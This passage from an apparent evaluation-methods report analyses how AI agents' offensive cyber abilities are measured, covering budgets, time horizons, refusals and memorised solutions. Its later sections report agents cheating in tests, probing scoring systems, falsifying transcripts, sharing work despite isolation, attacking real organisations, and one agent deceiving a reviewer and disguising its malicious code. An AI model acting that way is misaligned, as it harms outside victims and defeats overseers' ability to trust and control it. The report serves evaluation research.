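The older scaffolds' scores converged less than the paper suggests. The best score was 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o and 23% higher with GPT-5, but the gap in percentage points only fell from 12 to 9, and it was 11 with GPT-5.2. Deng and colleagues also report that the gap on the 13 single machines shrank from two machines to one, but this excludes Cochise, a scaffold specialised in Windows networks. Cochise stayed at four machines while the others rose to seven or eight, so the gap grew from two machines to four when it is included.

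With GPT-5.2, a plain terminal beat two of the four older scaffolds on the web tasks and scored within seven points of the best. This result is better evidence that old scaffolds have lost their value, because elaborate designs from 2024 and 2025 added little or nothing to a model that could already use a terminal well.

The same table shows that a good scaffold can still make a large difference. Moving the original PentestGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 raised its score by 26 points, and replacing it with PentestGPT-V2 added another 32. PentestGPT-V2 led the best older scaffold by 24 to 31 points with every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. However, most failures on web tasks come from poor tooling, so this lead is weak evidence of better planning.

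The evidence for the claim about planning comes mainly from the Windows network, where PentestGPT-V2 compromised three or four machines and the older scaffolds compromised at most two. This was true with all three models, but the test used one small network and models from 2025.

Newer models have since done well without specialised planning aids, overcoming obstacles that once seemed to need a better scaffold. RAND's researchers solved their CTF challenges with Claude Code and simple prompts. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded whether or not it had an extra record of its exploration. On Zero Energy, the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model always failed.

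These results do not show that planning failures have disappeared. When a model already solves a task every time, a better scaffold cannot raise the score, even if it would save hours of wasted work. On the longer target in *Big Enough to Break Out*, Claude Opus 5 used nearly all its decisions to explore the same two areas and never broke in. Deng and colleagues seem to be right that a better model doesn't guarantee good planning, but the failures now appear on harder targets than the ones they tested.

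## Experiments that change the budget, and comparison with human working time

Evaluators can also keep the agent the same and give it more tokens, turns or money. A budget limits how many failures an agent can have and still finish the task. Suppose the direct route through a task takes 1 million tokens and each dead end uses another 300,000. The agent can then hit 5 dead ends and still finish within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, 30 within 10 million, and 163 within 50 million.

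An agent that keeps repeating the same failed step gains little from extra tokens, so a success rate that keeps rising with the token budget is some evidence of recovery. This evidence is not conclusive, because a long task takes many tokens even when nothing goes wrong.

### Fifty million tokens and a thousand turns

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a study that AISI and Irregular ran jointly on models released before and during November 2025. Each organisation ran part of its private task set with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI used compaction to fit long histories into the context window, and Irregular used a similar method.

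The two limits may be closer than they look, because an agent rereads its history on every turn and those tokens count towards the total. With an average history of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 turns use 50 million tokens even if the model writes very little.

The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve them. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but by less.

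AISI says that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of the state of a task, recover from failures and plan over long runs. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. AISI did not count failed steps or recoveries, and any of the three weaknesses would make performance level off in the same way. Missing knowledge would too, since an agent that doesn't know the technique it needs will level off however well it handles errors. Old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so most of the difference probably comes from the models, though AISI says it cannot precisely separate the effects of model and scaffold.

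AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If B is the budget, the success rate is about

a + b log₂ B

so each doubling of the budget adds the same b percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the line stayed straight, the next 25 points would require 1.25 billion tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern on its two planned-route ranges, with no sign of a plateau.

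A logarithmic curve could arise without any recovery. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, and its tasks need from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the budget then lets the agent complete the same additional share of tasks. To attribute the rise to recovery, someone would have to read the transcripts of the late successes and check whether the agent spent the extra tokens escaping from dead ends or doing long work that went well.

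A single run is affordable even with the larger budgets. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while Irregular's averaged under $1 on easy challenges and up to $20 on most others, with a few approaching $100. Repeating runs makes a study expensive. At AISI's average, a hundred tasks with ten runs each would cost about $10,000. AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so more data could shift the curves and plateaus. It also notes that results from METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, suggest that some software tasks do not benefit from large budgets in the same way.

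### The same runs under a lower limit

If agents are run separately with a small budget and a large one, the results can differ because of luck as well as the budget. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, avoided this by running agents once with a high spending limit and then working out which runs would still have succeeded under a lower one. They didn't tell the agents about the limit, so the first part of each run would have gone the same way with the lower limit.

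The experiment used 39 Cybench challenges, with three runs per challenge and a limit of $2.10 per run, and tested a lower limit of $0.80 for comparison. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Succeeded within $0.80 | Succeeded within $2.10 | Later successes among runs unsolved at $0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 107 of 117 | 110 of 117 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 of 117 | 87 of 117 | 22 of 52 (42%) |
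| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89 of 117 | 101 of 117 | 12 of 28 (43%) |

GPT-5.5 gained least from the larger budget, but it had almost no room to improve. It refused seven runs, the same number it failed, so it apparently solved every run it attempted. Its flat curve is therefore not evidence of poor recovery.

The last column is more useful than the overall gain because it leaves out the runs that had already succeeded. For both Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, about four in ten of the runs still unsolved at $0.80 went on to succeed. Kassianik and colleagues say that extra budget typically lets agents explore longer, run more commands and have "more chances to recover from false starts". They did not count the false starts, so 42% is not a recovery rate. Some of those 22 Opus runs may have been slow without ever going wrong.

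The same amount of money also buys more attempts with some models than with others. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and some of DeepSeek's successes came after more than 800 calls. A dollar limit therefore allows a cheap model many more failed steps than an expensive one. A limit on turns would instead favour the model that makes fewer mistakes.

More money helped much less in a second test, where agents answered questions about recorded break-ins by searching security logs. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.0% with its original limit and 73.9% with the limit doubled to $4.20, a difference well within the range of chance. According to Kassianik and colleagues, the agent often spent the extra money on more searches after it had already missed the important evidence. These tasks are defensive, but an attacker's agent that overlooks a password early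 on could waste a larger budget in the same way.

### Cost per success

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed runs. In an invented example of how this cost changes with the budget, an evaluator gives an agent ten runs at one task under each of three limits.

| Limit | Average cost per run | Successes in ten runs | Cost per success |
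|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $4 | 2 | $20 |
| Medium | $10 | 6 | about $17 |
| High | $25 | 7 | about $36 |

Under the low limit, most runs stop before the agent can finish, so nearly all the spending goes to incomplete work. The medium limit costs $60 more and produces four more successes, at $15 each. The high limit costs another $150 and produces only one more success. The average cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the average so far, and rises once it costs more.

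AISI and Irregular found this dip on their difficult challenges. AISI expects costs to rise again because in most runs still going at that stage, the agent has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it cannot solve. Better recovery should move the dip to a larger budget, because more of the runs in trouble would eventually succeed. Harder tasks would also move it to a larger budget, so a shift is evidence of better recovery only if the tasks are identical.

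AISI suggests that evaluators can use the dip to estimate a model's capability without overspending. A budget set at the dip works for estimating what an attack would cost, but it would understate the most a model can do. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at the medium limit would miss a success. Such a budget could also miss the late solutions to 8% of AISI's tasks.

The dip also shows roughly when restarting is better than continuing. In the example, one run under the high limit succeeds 70% of the time and costs $25. If two runs under the medium limit are independent, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, and together they cost at most $20 on average. An attacker who could reset the target would therefore do better to abandon slow runs and start again. If failed attempts had locked an account or alerted a defender, the attacker would have to rely on the agent recovering within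 the run.

Published costs need checking before anyone compares them. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they seem to divide the cost of all three runs of each challenge by the number of challenges solved, so three successful runs of a challenge count as one. If the reported cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only one run of each challenge, the average run would have cost $1.70, more than twice that model's limit of $0.75. Dividing by the number of successful runs instead gives about $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

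On the same basis, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.34 per success under the $0.80 limit. The 12 extra successes under the higher limit of $2.10 cost about $1.54 each, so the model's average cost per success was already above its minimum.

A model can also have a low cost per success because it refuses most tasks. The cheapest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 106 of its 117 runs almost immediately and solved the equivalent of fewer than four challenges. Evaluators should therefore report the success rate alongside the cost, preferably at several budget limits.

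### How evaluators fit a time horizon

A budget study measures what an agent achieves with a given amount of computing, while a time horizon compares the agent with people. To calculate a time horizon, evaluators estimate how long each task would take a skilled human, run the agent on all the tasks, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time for a stricter standard. METR developed the method for software tasks.

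The success rate seldom falls neatly as tasks get longer, because some quick tasks are hard for an agent and some slow ones are easy. So evaluators fit a smooth curve. A common choice gives the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The fitting procedure picks the values of H and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. With H at two hours and b at 1, for example, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Horizons at different success rates are not comparable, even for the same model.

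A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is for a human, not how long the agent works. The agent may finish such a task in ten minutes, or use far more computing than a person would think reasonable.

### AISI's horizons

AISI calculates its horizons from its suite of short, self-contained tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run and a success rate of 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, is 16 minutes. AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare models over time. It did not calculate horizons from its ranges because it had only two.

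In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had been doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised that to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Leaving out any single model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks.

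Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the trend. AISI said in May 2026 that it could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. It is also unclear how far above the trend they are, because both models solved nearly all the longest tasks, and AISI has no tasks long enough to bring their success down to 80%. The longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, while the axis of AISI's chart runs to four days, according to The Decoder.

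The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so one unusually easy or hard task could noticeably shift the result. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Raising the token limit would not solve the problem, because success rates without a limit are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. Extending the trend to stronger models requires longer tasks.

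In July, AISI used the same suite to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges. This put it four months behind the leading closed models on the short tasks and seven months behind on the ranges. The gap is small, but it suggests that two models with similar scores on short tasks may not do equally well in a long attack.

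### Human time includes human mistakes

How long a task takes a person depends partly on how many dead ends they follow. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of predicting human completion times, includes a prompt for a language model to estimate how many minutes an experienced person would need for a Cybench task. The prompt includes a reminder that CTF challenges often contain time-consuming "rabbit holes".

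Tasks that take a human expert equally long count equally towards a time horizon, but they can differ in how much they test recovery. An expert might spend three and a half hours of a four-hour task on a false lead, while an agent that picks the right approach at once has nothing to recover from. Another four-hour task may be long but contain nothing that causes either the expert or the agent to make a serious mistake. A third may mislead both, and only this one tests the agent's recovery in any depth.

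Human completion times also depend on who attempts the tasks. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a notice recruiting professionals for one such study, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. Specialists probably follow fewer false leads than the average professional, which shortens the measured times and lowers the agent's horizon. Cybench's first-team times probably have the same bias, since the fastest team likely made fewer wrong turns than the others. Completion times also leave out anyone who gives up.

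### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published the result in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026). Ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates for the study's 291 tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours, both above the trend.

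The Lyptus study appears to extend earlier work by Peters. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. An update, *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), lists the weaknesses of that work. Each model had a single run per task, and the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, planned three to five runs per task, estimates from a paid professional, and two more sets of tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. The Lyptus study uses both of those sets.

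The two studies have similar doubling times but very different horizons. Going from six minutes to 3.1 hours takes about five doublings, which would take more than two years at one doubling every 5.7 months, but the models are less than a year apart. Some of the difference may be real acceleration, but much of it probably comes from the new human times, the extra runs and the different tasks. Horizons in hours are therefore only safe to compare within the same study.

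The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit was raised from 2 million to 10 million. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. The result is consistent with AISI's finding that recent models use large budgets well.

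The exact figure is less certain. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives the same two numbers but says that Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. It also lists no task longer than 6.8 hours. If both details are right, the 10.5-hour figure is longer than the longest task and depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

Rerunning only the failures also gives the model a second chance. If each failed run got one fresh attempt with no extra tokens, and the earlier successes still counted, the formula above with H at 3.1 hours shows the apparent horizon rising by luck alone to about 7.5 hours with b at 1, or about 4.8 hours with b at 2. These figures assume that separate runs of a task are independent, and the effect would be smaller if the model always failed the same tasks. The second attempts could still account for a substantial part of the increase.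 Running every task afresh at both token limits would separate the effect of the second attempt from that of the extra tokens.

According to The Decoder, the researchers took the higher figure as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress. The figure shows more directly that they had underestimated how capable the models were. Too small a token budget makes progress look slower only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI's comparison suggests that they do.

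### Longer horizons without better recovery

It is tempting to read longer horizons as evidence that agents recover better, because long tasks give them more opportunities to fail. But a longer horizon can also come from making fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent makes f failed steps for each hour that the task would take a human, and recovers from a share r of them. The run fails at the first failed step from which the agent doesn't recover. If failed steps occur at random, the chance of completing a task of length t is

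P(t) = e^(−f(1 − r)t)

and the 50% horizon is ln 2 / (f(1 − r)). This curve has a slightly different shape from the one evaluators usually fit, but it shows what the horizon can and cannot distinguish.

| Agent | Failed steps per hour | Recovery rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 80% | 1.7 hours |
| Makes half as many errors | 1 | 80% | 3.5 hours |
| Leaves half as many errors uncorrected | 2 | 90% | 3.5 hours |

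The second and third agents have the same horizon at every success rate, not just at 50%, so more runs or more precise human times would not distinguish them. Under a token limit, an agent that recovers from a failure in fewer tokens has more left for the rest of the task, so its horizon could rise even if it recovered from the same failures as before.

GPT-5.3 Codex is a useful test of the inference because Lyptus estimated its horizon and Irregular tested it on longer attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex found strong performance on individual tasks but no completed scenarios in CyScenarioBench. The model's performance fell when tasks required prolonged coordination or decisions that depended on timing. A horizon of 3.1 hours, or even 10.5, on self-contained tasks evidently did not enable it to complete attacks with many connected stages.

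Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the preceding model, gives a likely reason. The model seldom lacked an individual technique, but it was unreliable at ordering and adapting techniques over a long run in scenarios that required agents to track the target's state and recover from failed actions. Irregular adds that a different scaffold might have produced better results.

Those limits did not last long. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on Irregular's long attack scenarios, and that improvement is better evidence about recovery than a longer time horizon on short tasks, because an agent in a long attack has to deal with the effects of its earlier mistakes.

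## Refusals, known solutions, faulty tasks and routes outside the test

An agent can fail a long attack test because the model refuses to continue or because the task has no solution, and it can succeed because the model already knows the answer or breaks the rules of the test. Results therefore don't always reflect the agent's ability, so comparing models by them can be misleading. Some of these problems make agents look better at recovering from failed steps and others make them look worse, so evaluators can't correct for all of them with a single adjustment.

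### Refusals and safeguards

A model can refuse to continue an attack that it has the skill to finish. If evaluators score the run as a failure, they underestimate how well the agent can recover, because it never tried to. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly every run, so its low score barely measures how it handles errors.

Evaluators can instead leave refused runs out. Liu and colleagues excluded 12 refused runs by Claude Opus 4.7 on their ranges, but it is unclear what share of the runs that was. They mention the refusals in a note to the results for runs without hints, a setting with only 24 runs per model (eight ranges, three runs each). If all 12 came from that setting, half of its runs are missing, and counting them as zeros would lower the model's average there from 15% to about 7.5%. If the refusals were spread evenly over the three hint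 levels, the average would fall only to about 12.5%.

Leaving refusals out can also bias the result in either direction. If Opus 4.7 refused mostly on the hardest ranges, its remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. If it refused mostly after getting deep into a network, when the attack had become more obviously harmful, excluding those runs removed some of its best ones. Reporting how far each run had got before the refusal, and whether the last step had failed, would show which case is more accurate.

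A model can refuse a request itself, but developers also run classifiers alongside it, separate filters that block dangerous requests. AISI tests models with these classifiers switched off to measure the most a model can do, according to its *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test in which agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic calls this standard practice for cyber evaluations, in an assessment of four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during tests.

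Switching off the classifiers keeps a blocked request from being mistaken for a failure to recover. With them on, the test would partly measure how well an agent gets around a filter. Even with the classifiers off, a model may refuse because of its training. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, so a model's recovery rate with safeguards off may be a poor guide to how often a criminal using the public version would succeed.

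### Solutions the model already knows

Many CTF tasks come from past competitions whose contestants published their solutions. A model may have read a solution during training, or may find it online during a run. Either way, the agent looks better at recovering than it is. An agent that remembers the solution has fewer failed steps, and when a step fails, it has a good idea of what to try next. Looking up the answer can be even more misleading, because the agent gets stuck, searches the web, changes its approach and makes progress, which looks just like recovery even though someone else diagnosed the problem.

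*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents built on three older models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents solved 14.4% of tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which uses competition tasks from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3% of tasks in five live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. Memorised solutions may explain part of that gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder.

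The researchers then gave one of the agents a web search tool, and its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it followed a published solution. In one case it found a software package that contained the benchmark's flags.

If those success rates pool three models over the 180 tasks in the test, they correspond to 68 and 130 solved tasks, a gain of 62. There were enough cheating attempts to account for the whole gain, although some may have failed and others may have been on tasks the agent could solve anyway. Web search also has legitimate uses. Human contestants routinely look up techniques, so blocking search completely would remove a normal way of recovering from a failed step.

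In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told agents not to use prior knowledge of the task. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 attempts, each of which combined three tries. They attribute the fall largely to memorised solutions. They may be right, but if the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The instruction also told agents to rely only on their own reasoning, which might have discouraged them from using general security knowledge.

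The evidence on memorisation is mixed. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography challenges that had official solutions online with 65 that did not. Models did no better on the challenges with official solutions, and tended to do worse. This is some evidence against a large effect from memorisation, but organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, and contestants may have published unofficial solutions to the others. A stronger test would compare success on the same challenges before and after their solutions appeared, using models trained at different times.

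*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* takes a more direct approach by tracing where each flag came from. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags followed an exploit that was visible in the transcript. Most of the rest were not memorised. For 127 flags that first appeared in the model's reasoning, people checked the source:

| Source of the flag | Number |
|---|---|
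| Worked out in the reasoning | 115 |
| Recalled from training | 9 |
| Leaked by the material in the run | 1 |
| Guessed | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |

Only 9 of the study's 1,056 recovered flags were clearly recalled from memory. This probably understates how much memory helped. A model that had memorized the method but not the flag would still carry out the attack, and its transcript could look like an original solution. The stricter scoring rejects the 115 flags that models worked out in their reasoning, many of which are probably legitimate.

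Flags captured without a visible exploit can also distort counts of recovery. In those runs, only about half of the agent's moves between attack stages were forward, compared with 80% in runs with a genuine exploit. If an evaluator counted a recovery whenever the agent returned to an earlier stage and later captured a flag, the count would include many flags that the agent had merely come across. Security researchers who checked a sample of the labels agreed with the study's language-model judges on 93.5% of genuine solves and 86.7% of solves without a demonstrated exploit.

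### Faulty tasks and leftovers from earlier runs

A task with no working solution makes an agent look worse at recovering, as does a budget that is too small. On such a task, every line of attack fails, however sensibly the agent responds. If an agent recovers from 80% of its failed steps on working tasks, but a quarter of all its failed steps occur on broken tasks, its measured recovery rate is 60%. Broken tasks can easily account for a disproportionate share of failed steps, because an agent keeps failing on them until its budget runs out.

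Lee and colleagues found implementation problems in 26 (13%) of the 206 NYU CTF Bench tasks they considered for their comparison. Nine lacked files needed to build the target, seven had inconsistent setups, five had incomplete materials and five were in the wrong category. A task in the wrong category may still be solvable, but if all 26 were unsolvable, a perfect agent would score 87%.

The best response to an unsolvable task is to stop and report the problem, but a flag score gives no credit for this and some scaffolds don't allow it. In one incident Anthropic describes, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it couldn't abort its task.

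Agents also seem more likely to break the rules when a task is impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber task that a setup error had made unsolvable. The model kept trying to solve it and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident. Agents in the benchmark, ExploitGym, have to exploit known software flaws, and it is hard to confirm in advance that every flaw can be exploited.

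Other faults make an attack easier. The routing fault in Zero Energy, for example, let agents skip part of the attack. Progress left by an earlier run has the same effect. In the tests by Sperisen and colleagues, one model used what another had already achieved.

Resetting the target before each run, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't remove what an agent has left elsewhere. In the July test that AISI reported, one agent left accounts and other material on a public website, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them.

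Agents running at the same time can share progress too. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated exchanged messages and files, and reached some milestones they could not have reached alone. If an agent gets past an obstacle with another's help, its run is poor evidence of how well it recovers. Counting each run separately also overstates the amount of evidence. The confidence intervals in earlier sections assume independent runs, so they would be too narrow for agents that shared work.

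### Models that recognise a test

An agent that believes it is in a test has good reason to keep trying, because tests usually have a solution. It may also take less care to avoid causing damage or setting off an alarm. Both should make it look better at recovering than it would in a real attack. It could also deliberately hold back, which would make it look worse.

In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) had identified AISI by name and worked out who its operator was, despite measures to prevent this. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment during tests on software tasks. Neither result shows how much recognizing its environment changes an agent's performance after a failed step.

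The incidents at Anthropic show that a model can also mistake a real system for a test. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The company's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

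Here the model failed to correct a wrong hypothesis, even though it was good at overcoming practical obstacles. When it could not get an account it needed in one way, it found another. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but something about the long run seems to have kept it from changing its mind. Having a fresh copy check an agent's main assumptions might catch such errors.

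Another explanation is that the model's written statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak evidence that the statements were sometimes more confident than that activity indicated, or inconsistent with it. This is a problem for transcript studies of recovery, which often use an agent's written reasoning to judge whether it noticed a mistake. The agent's next actions are usually better evidence.

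A second model, built for internal research, spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real. It wrongly decided that it was using a copy of the entire internet, but later realised its mistake and stopped the attack. When researchers at Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. A recovery seen in a single transcript can be luck, and rerunning the agent from just before the recovery is a good way to check.

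### When breaking the rules looks like recovery

An agent that gets stuck on the intended route may find another that the evaluator didn't intend to allow. AISI calls this cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Examples include searching for a published solution, attacking a system that isn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

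This can meet most of the definition of recovery, because the agent notices that its approach is failing and changes it. It is evidence of adaptation, but it is not a valid solution and does not show that the agent could have overcome the obstacle the test was measuring.

All five models that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). More capable models did not consistently try to cheat more or less often. AISI treats the rates as lower limits because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some attempts. The rates include failed attempts, so they do not measure how much cheating inflated the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results,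 and says that, to the best of its knowledge, the published results include no successful cheating.

How evaluators count cheating can affect a result more than the difference between two generations of models. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
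| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

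A recovery rate has the same problem. Suppose an agent gets stuck 50 times. It finds a valid way forward in 25 cases, breaks the rules in 15 and makes no progress in 10. Its recovery rate is 50% if rule-breaking counts as failure, 71% if evaluators leave those cases out and 80% if it counts as success. Counting it as failure is the safest choice for a headline score, but it assumes the agent would not have found a valid route if the rule-breaking one had been closed. Leaving the cases out probably overstates the agent's ability to recover, because agents are more likely to cheat when they are badly stuck.

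The right choice also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An agent that breaks in through an out-of-scope neighbouring system shows a skill that would help in a real attack, since a criminal would not care about the scope. Tricking the scoring software would be useless against a real company. Evaluators could therefore report these two kinds of rule-breaking separately, alongside the valid solutions. They could also close the forbidden route and restart the agent from just before it left the task, to test directly whether it can recover within the rules.

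All of this depends on detecting the cheating, and asking the model is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often didn't reveal it either. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40%. At Anthropic, a monitoring system that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from the model's claims about being in a simulation that nothing real was at stake.

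The transcript may also be unreliable. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they obtained their flags, so they looked for ways to alter their records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Researchers who use transcripts to mark failed steps and recoveries should keep a separate record of the agent's actions where the agent cannot reach it.

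### The incidents of 2026

The test that AISI reported in July compared two cyber ranges using seven models. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because most of the activity came from one sustained effort and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

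In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people while seeking approval for it. After a human reviewer refused, the agent changed its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The agent responded to a failure by changing its approach, which is the kind of persistence these tests are meant to measure. A step count for the range would not have recorded this change, because the agent was trying to bypass the range. AISI says errors in some prompts had led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. These errors explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also acted this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

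AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from the test environment. The agents in the incidents at Anthropic had access by mistake. Those incidents involved four models and seven runs, and in the most serious one Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Researchers later built a simulated version that could not be solved within the rules. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

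The drop from 80% to 30% does not show that the newer models are worse at recovering from failed steps. In a task with no permitted solution, stopping is a better decision than finding a harmful way around the obstacle, but a test that rewards only progress would score it lower. It is also unclear how the newer models would behave outside a simulation, because they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

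METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They were trying to get credit for tasks that many of them could not solve, so their teamwork and persistence are evidence of adaptation but provide little evidence about whether they could have recovered on the intended route.

After its own incident, AISI said it would no longer grant internet access by default. Its agents had none on Zero Energy, so their results are harder to compare with those from earlier tests that allowed it.
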